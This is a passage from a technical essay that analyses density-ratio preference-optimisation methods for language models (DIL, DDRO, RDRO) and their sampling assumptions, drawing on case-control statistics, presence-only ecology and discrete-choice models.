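The derivation also requires the negative to be independent of the chosen response. In a preference pair the two are dependent, because the label decides which candidate becomes the negative. The ratios learned with this loss therefore depend on the source of the negatives. C's ratio would be 1.79 times A's if the negatives were fresh samples from the base distribution, and 3.65 times A's if they were rejected responses to the same prompt, shuffled among the pairs. On the pairs as collected, it is 4 times A's, which is the Bradley–Terry strength ratio.

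### What the benchmark results test

Xiao and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, for summarization and Anthropic-HH, about 170,000 conversations with paired replies, for dialogue. In both cases they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare its outputs with those of the supervised model they started from and with the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) was the strongest of the other methods on average.

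| Comparison | DIL | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, against the supervised model | 75.5 | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| TL;DR, against chosen responses | 60.3 | 57.6 | 58.9 |
| Anthropic-HH, against the supervised model | 73.3 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Anthropic-HH, against chosen responses | 65.0 | 59.4 | 63.4 |

They also trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. DIL had the best score on all six with Llama and on four with Mistral. It differed most clearly from DPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Mistral scored 28.1 and Llama 46.3 before this training. DPO lowered those scores to 21.8 and 38.7, while DIL raised them to 32.2 and 49.0.

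None of this tests whether rejected responses can replace reference samples. Every version of DIL in the paper uses the rejected responses, and no experiment in the main text or appendix uses responses sampled from the reference policy. Such an experiment would have been easy to run, since the reference was an open model that could generate as many responses as needed.

Other choices could account for DIL's lead. The logistic and least-squares versions of the ratio loss have the same ideal solution, but with Llama the logistic version scored 47.4 on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, and the least-squares version scored 42.8. That gap is wider than the one between least-squares DIL and the best competing method. The experiments also average log-probabilities over a response's tokens to keep length from dominating, so the trained quantity is no longer the density ratio in the derivation.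 For a 200-token response, a per-token ratio of 1.01 corresponds to a ratio of 7.3 for the whole response.

The ranking did not hold in another study either. In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with ten methods, including their own. On GSM8K, the supervised model scored 32.3, DPO 36.5 and DIL 28.4, which reverses the original order. They do not state which version of the DIL loss they used, so the result is weak evidence against DIL. It still makes the original benchmark scores a poor basis for a claim about sampling.

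### What the loss estimates instead

When the first average uses rejected responses, each response contributes $\tfrac12 p_-(y)\,g(y)^2-p_+(y)\,g(y)$, and the minimum moves to $g(y)=p_+(y)/p_-(y)$. DIL then estimates the chosen-to-rejected ratio, which is 0.64 for A, 1.22 for B and 2.33 for C. The chosen-to-reference ratios would be 0.78, 1.10 and 1.40.

Multiplying the reference probabilities by these ratios gives 0.32, 0.37 and 0.47, which sum to 1.15, so the products no longer form a distribution. The sum exceeds 1 whenever some responses win more often than others, because the ratio equals $w/(1-w)$, which curves upward, and win rates average one half under the base distribution. The claim that the solution normalises itself therefore fails for any pairs of independent draws that carry information about quality.

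Rescaling the products to sum to one gives C a probability of 0.40. A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so training has to minimize the loss under that constraint, and doing this exactly gives C 0.42. Both values overshoot the target of 0.28, which is C's probability in the distribution the model is supposed to imitate.

The published win rates are consistent with this account. A model that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would beat them half the time with any judge, because both would follow the same distribution. DIL's models beat them 60% and 65% of the time. Sampling at a low temperature can also raise a win rate, so these results don't prove the account, but a model that wins this often is doing something other than imitation.

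Xiao and colleagues write that they fine-tuned the reference policy for summarization and dialogue on the chosen responses, although their appendix mentions this only for dialogue. If that fine-tuning had worked perfectly, the reference would already equal $p_+$, the true ratio would be 1 for every response, and DIL would have nothing to learn. Yet in the example, using rejected responses would still move C from 0.28 to about 0.50. The large gains over the supervised model must therefore come mostly from the contrast with rejected responses, or from imperfect initial fine-tuning.

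UltraFeedback has a further mismatch because models other than the Mistral or Llama reference policy wrote the candidates. Even an unfiltered sample of those candidates would represent $\mu$, not the reference policy.

Pooling the two halves of each pair, which Xiao and colleagues mention and pass over, would repair the first problem, since for pairs of independent draws the pool follows $\mu$. Lv and colleagues arrive at a loss of this kind by another route, an argument about mutual information. With $\rho$ again standing for $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, their loss for one pair is

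$$\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{\rho(y_w)}\Big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+\rho(y_w)\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+\rho(y_l)\big).$$

The first term treats the chosen response as data, and the other two treat an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses as noise. The best $\rho$ is then $p_+/\big(\tfrac12p_++\tfrac12p_-\big)$, which equals $p_+/\mu$ for pairs of independent draws. Chosen responses now count as both data and noise, so the loss stops raising a chosen response's probability once it reaches twice the reference policy's. Two is also the largest chosen-to-base ratio that such pairs allow. But UltraFeedback's pairs come from four candidates, so the correct mixture there would be one part chosen to three parts rejected, and the limit would be four.

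Lv and colleagues report 40.2 on GSM8K for this method, higher than DPO and DIL in their runs. A direct test of the substitution would compare their loss with the logistic version of DIL under the same conditions, because the two differ only in the noise term.

### When the substitution is defensible

The case for using rejected responses is stronger when each prompt has more candidates. If dataset builders pair the best of many candidates with a random other one, the estimated ratio for a typical chosen response stays at about twice its true value, but this matters less when the ratio is large, because DIL's reward is the logarithm of the ratio. With 64 candidates, the median chosen response has a chosen-to-base ratio of about 32 and a chosen-to-rejected ratio of about 64, so its reward is about 4.2 instead of 3.5. This argument is weak for UltraFeedback, which has only four candidates per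 prompt, and it doesn't apply to candidates that other models wrote.

A second defence is that imitation need not be the goal. Developers want better answers than the average chosen response, and pushing harder away from rejected text may help produce them. Using rejected responses in place of the base distribution moves DIL away from its stated target and towards the policy that RLHF would have produced. In the three-response example, the constrained DIL solution is (0.26, 0.32, 0.42), which matches the RLHF optimum at $\beta=1$ to two decimals. With only two possible responses, the two solutions agree exactly if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reference policy is the base distribution.

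Fresh reference samples would give the correct ratio, but they would also have a drawback. The rejected responses would drop out of the loss, so the model would learn what labellers dislike only from its absence among the chosen responses.

These are good reasons to contrast chosen responses with rejected ones, but they do not make the rejected ones reference samples. A developer can also get the contrast without treating them as such. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) applies the same family of ratio losses to the odds that a labeller would have reversed a given pair. Swapping the two responses in a record provides the other side of that ratio, so the method needs no reference samples and keeps DPO's ideal solution. With Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, the least-squares version beat the preferred responses 50.5% of the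 time, against 48.5% for DPO. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with the same model and dataset, DPO reached 59.4%. The eleven-point difference between these two DPO results is larger than DIL's lead over DPO, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of a few points.

### Negatives that the model did write

The contrastive derivation holds much better for methods that use real samples from the model as negatives. Self-play fine-tuning, introduced in 2024, was an early example for language models, and it needs no preference labels. Each round treats human-written answers as chosen and the current model's answers to the same prompts as rejected, then trains with a loss like DPO's that uses the current model as the reference. The negatives and the denominator therefore come from the same distribution, and the chosen and rejected answers are independent given the prompt.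 If the model's answers ever match the human answers in distribution, no classifier can separate them and there is nothing left for training to correct.

*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies the reward that DIL aims for to image generators. KL-regularised reinforcement learning reproduces a data distribution exactly when the reward is the log ratio of data to base model. The paper estimates this ratio with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real images from those generated by the base model. For one generator, SiT, a standard measure of distance from real images fell from 9.38 to 2.62.

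Two of their findings bear on language models. A discriminator trained from scratch on raw images reached 95% accuracy but produced the worst generator they compared, so correct negatives are not enough if the classifier relies on irrelevant differences. They therefore restricted the discriminator to features from a pretrained vision model. They also found that multiplying the reward by 5 or 10 gave better images than the theoretically correct multiplier of 1, while a multiplier of 40 made the generator collapse. This gives some support to the idea that a moderate overshoot is useful. However, a developer can tune their multiplier, whereas in DIL the win rates in the dataset fix the size of the overshoot.

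In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) train a discriminator to separate demonstrations from a language-model policy's own responses, and use its output as a reward. The demonstrations were 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adult or child readers. The discriminator sees eight features of a response, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. After supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, Qwen2.5-3B won 79.0% of decided comparisons against the original model. Adding the discriminator reward raised this to 85.8%, while adding DPO, with demonstrations as chosen and saved policy responses as rejected, raised it to 82.0%. The 95% intervals for the two methods overlap. DPO won only 46.9% when it started from the original model without fine-tuning, even though the rejected responses were genuine model samples.

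Their appendix also states a general rule that, in pairwise training on such data, the best score follows the log ratio of the demonstration distribution to whichever policy supplied the rejected responses.

That policy changes during training, so even genuine samples go out of date. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the discriminator once and then froze it, the fine-tuned model learned to write longer answers, because length had distinguished the demonstrations from the model's early samples. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate dropped to 58.1%, well below that of the supervised model. Retraining the discriminator on recent responses kept answers near 650 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate.

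## The view that chosen and rejected responses together make up the base distribution

Direct imitation learning overshoots its target because it treats rejected responses as a full sample of the reference policy's output. Higuchi and Suzuki treat them as one part of that output. Their method, direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), also trains a model to reproduce the chosen responses. It assumes that the reference policy wrote the candidates and that labellers sorted them into preferred and unpreferred ones:

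$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = t\,p_+(y\mid x) + (1-t)\,p_-(y\mid x).$$

The positive share $t$ is the fraction of candidates that are preferred. The equation holds with $t=1/2$ for pairs of independent draws from the reference policy, and with $t=1/4$ when the builders pair the best of four such draws with one of the other three, picked at random.

### From the mixture to a loss

Dividing the equation by $p_+$ and rearranging gives the rejected-to-chosen ratio:

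$$\frac{p_-}{p_+} = \frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p_+} - t\right).$$

DDRO replaces $p_+$ on the right-hand side with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$. The result, $g_\theta$, is the model's current estimate of the ratio, and it is correct exactly when $\pi_\theta = p_+$.

Higuchi and Suzuki measure the error of the guess with a Bregman divergence. They take a convex curve, draw its tangent at the guessed ratio, and measure how far the curve lies above that tangent at the true ratio. The gap is zero only if the guess is right. The true ratio is unknown, but it enters the calculation only as a multiplier inside an average over chosen responses. Multiplying by $p_-/p_+$ turns an average over chosen responses into an average over rejected ones, so two piles of samples are enough to compute the loss. With the curve they use, it becomes

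$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_+}\big[\log(1+g_\theta(y))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_-}\big[\log(1+1/g_\theta(y))\big],$$

which is the loss of a classifier that separates chosen from rejected responses. It makes no use of which chosen response beat which rejected one, so it also works on single responses labelled good or bad.

At $t=1/2$, with $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as before and constants omitted, a chosen response contributes $-\log\rho(y_w)$ to the loss and a rejected one contributes $-\log(2-\rho(y_l))$. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on chosen responses. The second fits $2\pi_{\text{ref}}-\pi_\theta$, what remains of the reference distribution after removing the trained policy's share, to the rejected responses.

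In the example with responses A, B and C, where the base distribution is also the reference policy, the loss is lowest when $\rho$ is 0.78 for A, 1.10 for B and 1.40 for C. The trained policy is then (0.39, 0.33, 0.28), the distribution of the chosen responses. These probabilities already sum to one, so they need no rescaling.

### What the consistency theorem covers

An estimator is statistically consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grow. Higuchi and Suzuki object that methods built on the Bradley–Terry model lose this property whenever preferences do not fit the model. Their example is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with the same probability, other than one half. No scores can produce this cycle, because the three score differences would have to be equal and add up to zero, which would make each probability one half. DDRO doesn't have this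 problem, since the chosen responses follow some distribution however labellers decide.

DDRO doesn't learn the cycle either. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, each wins half its comparisons, so the chosen responses follow the reference policy and DDRO leaves the policy unchanged. DPO also leaves it unchanged, because its best-fitting scores are all equal. DDRO avoids a wrong model of pairwise preferences by targeting only how often each response wins.

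The theorem bounds the squared difference between the learned probabilities and $p_+$, averaged over chosen responses. One term in the bound depends on how closely the model can fit $p_+$, and the rest shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. But the bound also contains the factor $1/m_+^2$, where $m_+$ is the smallest nonzero probability that $p_+$ gives to any response. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. The factor is then about $10^{120}$, so the bound is useless for any dataset people could collect.

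The loss was also hard to train with. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient. One possible cause is the term $-\log(2-\rho(y_l))$ in the formula for $t=1/2$, which goes to infinity as a rejected response's probability approaches twice its reference value and is undefined beyond that point. In a 200-token response, raising each token's probability 0.35% above its reference value is enough to double the probability of the whole response.

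They therefore applied the function $S(z)=\log\sigma(z)$ to each term, which flattens large losses. This also moves the minimum. At $t=1/2$ the two terms become $-\log(2+\rho(y_w))$ and $-\log(4-\rho(y_l))$, again up to constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p_+}{2+\rho}=\frac{p_-}{4-\rho}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = 6w-2$$

for pairs of independent draws, where the original loss gives $\rho=2w$. Every response's departure from its reference probability triples. A falls to 34% of its reference probability instead of 78%, and a response that wins fewer than a third of its comparisons goes to zero. C's ratio would be 2.2, which is past the limit of 2. The consistency theorem therefore doesn't apply to the loss that Higuchi and Suzuki used in their experiments. They also left the KL penalty out of the gradient, again for stability, so no separate penalty held the policy near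 the reference.

### A ratio with an upper limit

Takahashi and colleagues, in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, trace the instability to the ratio $p_-/p_+$, which has no upper limit. If labellers never choose a certain response but sometimes reject it, its ratio is infinite. Their method, relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), keeps the mixture assumption and estimates

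$$\frac{p_+}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{p_+}{t\,p_+ + (1-t)\,p_-} \;\le\; \frac1t.$$

The limit follows because the denominator is never smaller than $t\,p_+$. The policy's own ratio $\rho$ serves directly as the estimate. The natural loss needs an average over reference samples, and the mixture supplies it from the two labelled piles:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_+}\big[(1+t)\log(1+\rho(y))-\log\rho(y)\big] + (1-t)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_-}\big[\log(1+\rho(y))\big].$$

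At $t=1/2$ this is term for term the loss that Lv and colleagues derived from mutual information.

Training on this loss raises the probability of a chosen response until it reaches $1/t$ times its reference value, and lowers it beyond that point. It lowers the probability of a rejected response less strongly as the response becomes improbable. The weight on each response's gradient stays between −1 and 1, so one extreme ratio can't dominate an update. Gradient clipping, the usual remedy for spikes, doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks the total gradient only after extreme responses have set its direction.

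Takahashi and colleagues prove a bound similar to DDRO's, without the factor $1/m_+^2$. That is a large improvement, but both bounds are on squared differences between probabilities. If two models give every long answer a probability below $10^{-60}$, the squared difference for each answer is below $10^{-120}$, even if one model writes good answers and the other writes bad ones. A small squared difference is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what labellers prefer.

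### The same mixture in other fields

Economists have faced the same mixture when they had a sample of people who made some choice but no separate sample of people who did not. *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls* (Imbens and Lancaster, 1993) gives the example of a sample of people in the labour force and a random sample of the population from a survey that did not ask about work. The second sample is a "contaminated" control group because it includes an unknown number of people in the labour force.

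Let $f(x)$ be the share of the population with attributes $x$, $P(x)$ the probability that a person with those attributes is a case, and $q$ the share of cases in the population. The attributes of cases have distribution $P(x)f(x)/q$, and those of the population have distribution $f(x)$. Dividing the first by the second gives $P(x)/q$. The two samples can therefore be used to estimate how much more likely one kind of person is to be a case than another, but not how likely either is.

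For preference pairs, $P$ is the win rate and $q$ is the positive share. C's chosen-to-base ratio of 1.40 is its win rate divided by $t$, so a win rate of 70% with $t=1/2$ and a win rate of 35% with $t=1/4$ would both give this ratio.

When researchers know from another source what share of an unlabelled sample is positive, they can include it in the model. In *Explaining Recruitment to Extremism*, Cerina, Barrie and colleagues (2022) compared Islamic State recruits from nine countries with respondents to population surveys, some of whom might have become recruits later. If a proportion $\pi$ of the population are recruits, a survey of $n_u$ people should contain about $\pi n_u$ recruits, and the regression can correct for that number. The correction is often small because recruits are rare. If one man in 10,000 joined, a survey of 10,000 men would include about one recruit. By contrast,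 in an unlabelled sample of language-model responses with $t=1/2$, half the "controls" would be positives.

Ecologists have the same problem with museum and herbarium records, which list where people found a species but not where they looked and failed to find it. They usually compare these *presence-only* data with random locations in the region. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) explains why such records give only the relative frequency of a species across locations. They don't give its absolute level, partly because the number of records also depends on the observers. A common species that few people report can produce the same records as a rare one that many people report. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) shows that more records of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, and adds data from surveys that also record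 absences.

In machine learning, the corresponding problem is positive-unlabeled learning, in which a classifier learns from known positives and a pool of unlabelled items. The standard assumption is that the labelled positives were "selected completely at random", meaning they are a random sample of all positives. Divino, Golini and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Modeling and MCMC Computation in Linear Logistic Regression for Presence-only Data*, state the ecological version of this assumption, which is that once we know whether the species is present at a site, the site's other features have no effect on whether it enters the sample. The assumption fails if collectors mostly search near roads, and a model may then wrongly predict that the species favours sites near roads.

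Whether chosen responses meet the assumption depends on what "positive" means. If a positive is a response that won its comparison, the dataset contains every positive and the assumption holds. If a positive is a good answer, a best-of-four rule violates the assumption, because it chooses only the best of the four and may reject other good answers. Voluntary user ratings can violate it too, since people don't rate a random sample of the answers they like.

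### What it takes to find the positive share

With only chosen and base samples, we can subtract any fraction $t$ of the chosen distribution from the base distribution as long as no probability becomes negative. In the three-response example, C's probability reaches zero first. C makes up 20% of the base responses and 28% of the chosen responses, so $t$ can be at most 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71. Each value of $t$ up to that limit implies a different distribution of rejected responses.

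| Assumed $t$ | Implied rejected A | Implied rejected B | Implied rejected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

All four rows fit the chosen and base samples perfectly. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, call the ecological version of this problem ill-defined unless the analyst adds an assumption. A common assumption is that some kind of item is certain to be positive, which selects the largest $t$ that fits. Here that gives 0.71, which is wrong because C loses 30% of its comparisons. The analyst can instead assume that the probability of being positive follows a particular curve, such as a logistic one. Imbens and Lancaster show that this can generally identify the share, but the answer depends on the curve being right.

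Without a base sample, chosen and rejected responses are even less informative, because any $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a possible base distribution. Coston and Kennedy face the same problem in case-control studies where the outcome rate is unknown. They have the analyst specify a plausible range for the rate and calculate the answer across it.

All three samples together determine the share. Solving the mixture equation for $t$ gives

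$$t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-p_-(y)}{p_+(y)-p_-(y)}$$

for any response whose chosen and rejected frequencies differ. For A this is (0.50 − 0.61)/(0.39 − 0.61), which is 0.5, and B and C also give 0.5. With three or more responses there are more equations than unknowns, so the estimates can disagree, and if they do (beyond sampling noise), the mixture assumption is false.

Suppose the reference policy writes four candidates, a perfect labeller ranks them, and the builders store only the best and the worst. The estimates of $t$ are then 0.50 from A, 0.84 from B and 0.34 from C. Although the reference policy wrote every response, no mixture fits, because the builders discarded the middle two.

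The assumption can also fail when a model other than the reference policy wrote the responses. Suppose the pairs come from the usual base distribution, but the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. All three estimates are then negative. The reference policy produces A more often than A appears even in the rejected pile, so no mixture of the two piles can match the policy's distribution.

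Nobody can count how often a long answer recurs, but the same formula works for the average of any measurable feature. Suppose stronger models wrote both the chosen and rejected responses to a set of arithmetic problems, and 70% of the chosen and 50% of the rejected responses are correct, compared with 40% of a small reference model's answers. The estimate of $t$ is (40 − 50)/(70 − 50), or −0.5, which rules out the mixture because a mixture weight can't be negative. A developer could run this check on length, correctness or refusals by sampling the reference policy on the dataset's prompts. Neither the DDRO nor the RDRO paper reports such a check.

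### The mixture in the data these methods used

Higuchi and Suzuki trained four models (Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and LLaMA 7B) on two datasets made from UltraFeedback. None of these models is among the 17 that wrote UltraFeedback's responses, so there is no reason to expect the mixture to hold. They don't give the value of $t$ they used. One of the datasets pairs the best of four candidates with a random other, as Zephyr's did, so the chosen responses' share of the mixture would be 1/4 even if the reference policy had written the candidates.

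Takahashi and colleagues set $t$ to the fraction of preferred responses in each dataset. UF-G is a subset of UltraFeedback filtered by helpfulness, with one labelled response per prompt. It has 6,088 preferred and 9,644 non-preferred responses, so $t$ is 0.39. MIX-14K splits pairs from three sources into 6,750 preferred and 6,750 non-preferred responses, so $t$ is 0.5.

The fraction of preferred responses in a dataset equals the positive share only if the builders kept every labelled candidate or a random sample of them. In a dataset of pairs, half the responses are always chosen ones, whether each pair was selected from two candidates or 64. UF-G's fraction of 0.39 could be a true positive share, but it would describe the models that wrote those responses, not the Qwen and Llama models being trained.

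Using the wrong share $t$ changes which policy minimises RDRO's loss. If a perfect labeller in the example picks the best of four responses from the reference policy, and that response is paired with one of the others at random, C makes up 59% of the chosen responses. With the correct $t$ of 1/4, RDRO's loss is lowest when the policy also produces C 59% of the time, but with $t=1/2$ it is lowest at about 45%.

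The cost of the wrong reference policy is larger. Without the mixture assumption, the loss for each response is lowest at

$$\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\frac{p_+}{t\,p_+ + (1-t)\,p_-},$$

before any adjustment to make the probabilities sum to one. With the correct share, the fraction is the chosen-to-base ratio of the models that wrote the data. Training transfers this ratio to a different model. For the reference policy that produces C 10% of the time, C rises to about 15%, while 28% of the chosen responses are C. This is an improvement, and it may be all that a developer wants, but the policy doesn't converge to the preferred distribution however much data there is.

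The developer could also avoid the assumption by sampling from the reference policy, which it already has. RDRO uses rejected responses and $t$ only to reconstruct an average over the reference policy's output, and the developer can estimate that average directly from the new samples. The loss then needs neither $t$ nor rejected responses, and its ideal solution is $p_+$ no matter which model wrote the chosen responses. The drawback, as with direct imitation learning, is that training would no longer use the rejected responses.

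### When the share differs between prompts

Both methods use one $t$ for all prompts. This is reasonable for pairwise comparisons, because a labeller who picks one of two responses chooses half of them whether the prompt is easy or hard. The share of chosen responses can still vary if a dataset combines sources with different numbers of candidates per prompt.

Labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are different because the share of acceptable answers can vary by prompt. A model may give acceptable answers to 90% of requests for a greeting and 10% of requests for a proof. If 10% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are acceptable and labellers accept exactly those, a policy that matched $p_+$ would always give an acceptable answer. RDRO's loss leads to that policy with $t=0.1$. With $t=0.5$, the loss is lowest when only about a quarter of the policy's answers are acceptable,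 because it starts to push a good answer's probability down once that probability has doubled. Using a single average share for all prompts therefore limits improvement on those where the model is weakest.

UF-G has a related problem. RDRO's derivation assumes that preferred and non-preferred responses answer prompts from the same distribution. When each prompt has only one labelled response, more of the preferred responses come from easy prompts and more of the non-preferred ones from hard prompts, so the classifier can partly learn to recognise easy prompts.

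Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the share may vary in both their datasets, and suggest estimating it for each prompt with a small model. They list the need for fully labelled data as another limitation and propose positive-unlabeled learning as a way to add unlabelled responses. These responses would help more if they came from the reference policy, because researchers could then use them to test the mixture as well as to enlarge the dataset.

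### Benchmark results

Higuchi and Suzuki compared DDRO with two other methods that learn from single labelled responses. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses a loss based on a psychological theory of gains and losses, and binary classifier optimization (BCO) trains the policy to classify responses as good or bad. DDRO had the best score with all four models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers, KTO won by 14 to 15 points with each model, for example 73.6% to 58.4% with the smallest Pythia. Some of the other benchmarks don't show which method is better, because the Pythia models solved under 3% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems and scored around 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options.

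On the best-of-four pairs, DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 4 to 8 points with every model, even though DDRO ignored the pairing. It is hard to attribute this result to the mixture assumption, because the assumption was probably false for these data and the flattened loss has a different target in any case.

Takahashi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and repeated each run three times. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates in percent against a version of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length.

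| Dataset | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| MIX-14K, as pairs | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

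RDRO's lead on UF-G is statistically significant for both Llama models. On MIX-14K it performs about as well as DDRO. DPO is well ahead with the Qwen models but behind with the Llama models, so the value of keeping the pairs together seems to depend on the model. The training curves for Llama 8B on UF-G support the stability argument, because DDRO moved the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses much further from the reference policy than RDRO did. We would also expect this from the tripling in DDRO's flattened loss.

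Takahashi and colleagues also varied the share $t$ and found that RDRO beat DDRO on UF-G at every value they tried. They see this as an advantage, because a developer need not know the share precisely. But the share determines the loss's target distribution. If very different targets give similar win rates, then either one pass through the data at a low learning rate leaves the model far from all of them, or the benchmark isn't sensitive to the differences between them. In both cases the results are evidence that the loss trains well, but they provide little evidence about whether chosen and rejected responses together make up the reference policy.

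### What "the preferred distribution" is

Higuchi and Suzuki describe their target as the true distribution of human-preferred responses. Takahashi and colleagues add that a particular annotator defines this distribution, so it does not represent a preference that all people share. The distribution also depends on the policy that wrote the candidates. For pairs drawn independently from the base distribution $\mu$, it is $2\mu w$, where $w$ is each response's win rate.

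In the example, a perfectly trained DDRO or RDRO model produces C 28% of the time, compared with 42% for the RLHF policy at $\beta=1$ and more than 99% at $\beta=0.1$. To raise C's share further with these methods, a developer has to start from better candidates. Taking the best of four raises the target for C to 59% with a perfect labeller. Collecting new pairs from the trained model and training again raises C's share from 28% to 38%.

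A developer might instead lower $t$. Takahashi and colleagues suggest treating it as a regularization parameter, since a smaller value lets the policy move further from the reference. But lowering $t$ also changes what the loss estimates. As $t$ approaches zero, the mixture in the denominator becomes the rejected distribution alone, and RDRO becomes the logistic version of direct imitation learning. In the example, that gives C about 40% instead of 28%.

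## The view that the sampling scheme drops out

The density-ratio methods have to estimate an average over the base or reference distribution from labelled responses. A reward model fitted to intact pairs doesn't need this average, because the Bradley–Terry model describes the labeller's choice between two responses and has no term for where those responses came from.

### Modelling the label given the pair

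For two draws from the base distribution, the probability of a record in which $y_1$ wins is a product of four factors, and its logarithm is

$$\log\rho(x)+\log\mu(y_1\mid x)+\log\mu(y_2\mid x)+\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Only the last term contains the reward, so the rewards that maximise that term also make the whole dataset most probable. An analyst who knows nothing about $\mu$ therefore loses nothing by ignoring the other terms. The argument holds even if the draws aren't independent. Two different models could write the responses, or the builders could pick the pairs by hand, as long as the label doesn't affect which pairs enter the dataset.

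Economists call this model the binary logit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the reward-model loss is the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss for a choice between two alternatives. Since the 1970s, statisticians have studied how sampling affects such models, and two of their results are directly relevant to preference data.

### Case-control data and the lost intercept

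Suppose the log-odds of a disease are $\alpha+\beta z$, where $z$ is a person's exposure, the slope $\beta$ measures its effect and the intercept $\alpha$ sets the overall level. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty in RLHF.) In a case-control study, investigators recruit a fraction $s_1$ of the people who are ill and a fraction $s_0$ of those who are healthy. This multiplies everyone's odds of being ill by $s_1/s_0$, so within the study the log-odds are

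$$\alpha+\log\frac{s_1}{s_0}+\beta z.$$

Sampling by outcome changes the intercept but not the slope. Pearce's example has 20,000 women, of whom 3,000 fell ill. If investigators recruit all 3,000 and an equal number of the 17,000 who did not, the odds of illness rise from 0.11 in the population to 0.63 in the study for unexposed women, and from 0.25 to 1.42 for exposed women. The odds ratio is 2.25 in both the population and the study.

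Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, proved that analysts can fit an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data as if they had followed people forward in time. The regression gives the right odds ratios and, in large samples, the right standard errors. According to Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, J. A. Anderson had shown this in 1972 for exposures with a limited set of values, and Prentice and Pyke removed the restriction. A case-control study provides no information about the intercept $\alpha$ unless the investigators know the sampling fractions from another source.

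The result is surprising because the regression models disease given exposure, while the investigators sampled exposure given disease. *Retrospective-prospective symmetry in the likelihood and Bayesian analysis of case-control studies* (Byrne and Dawid, 2012) traces the result to the fact that the odds ratio can be computed from either conditional distribution. Quantities without this property can't be estimated from data sampled this way. The paper's example is the correlation between two normally distributed variables.

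For preference data, the theorem applies to whichever regression the analyst specifies. In the three-response example, a regression that predicts each label from the response alone recovers the pooled odds ratio of 3.65 for C against A, whereas one that includes both responses in each pair recovers the strength ratio of 4.

### McFadden's correction

*Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (McFadden, 1978) addresses a problem closer to preference learning. A household chooses one dwelling out of a whole city, and the dwellings it turned down are too numerous to include in a model. The analyst would like to use only the chosen dwelling and a few of the others.

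McFadden assumes the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to any number of options. Option $i$ has a score $V_i$, and a person picks it from the full set $C$ with probability proportional to $e^{V_i}$. The odds between two options then don't depend on what else is available. Let $\pi(D\mid i)$ be the probability that the analyst ends up with the smaller set $D$ when the person chose $i$. Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, set out the derivation by Bayes' rule:

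$$P(i\mid D)=\frac{\pi(D\mid i)\,P(i\mid C)}{\sum_{j\in D}\pi(D\mid j)\,P(j\mid C)}=\frac{e^{V_i+\log\pi(D\mid i)}}{\sum_{j\in D}e^{V_j+\log\pi(D\mid j)}}.$$

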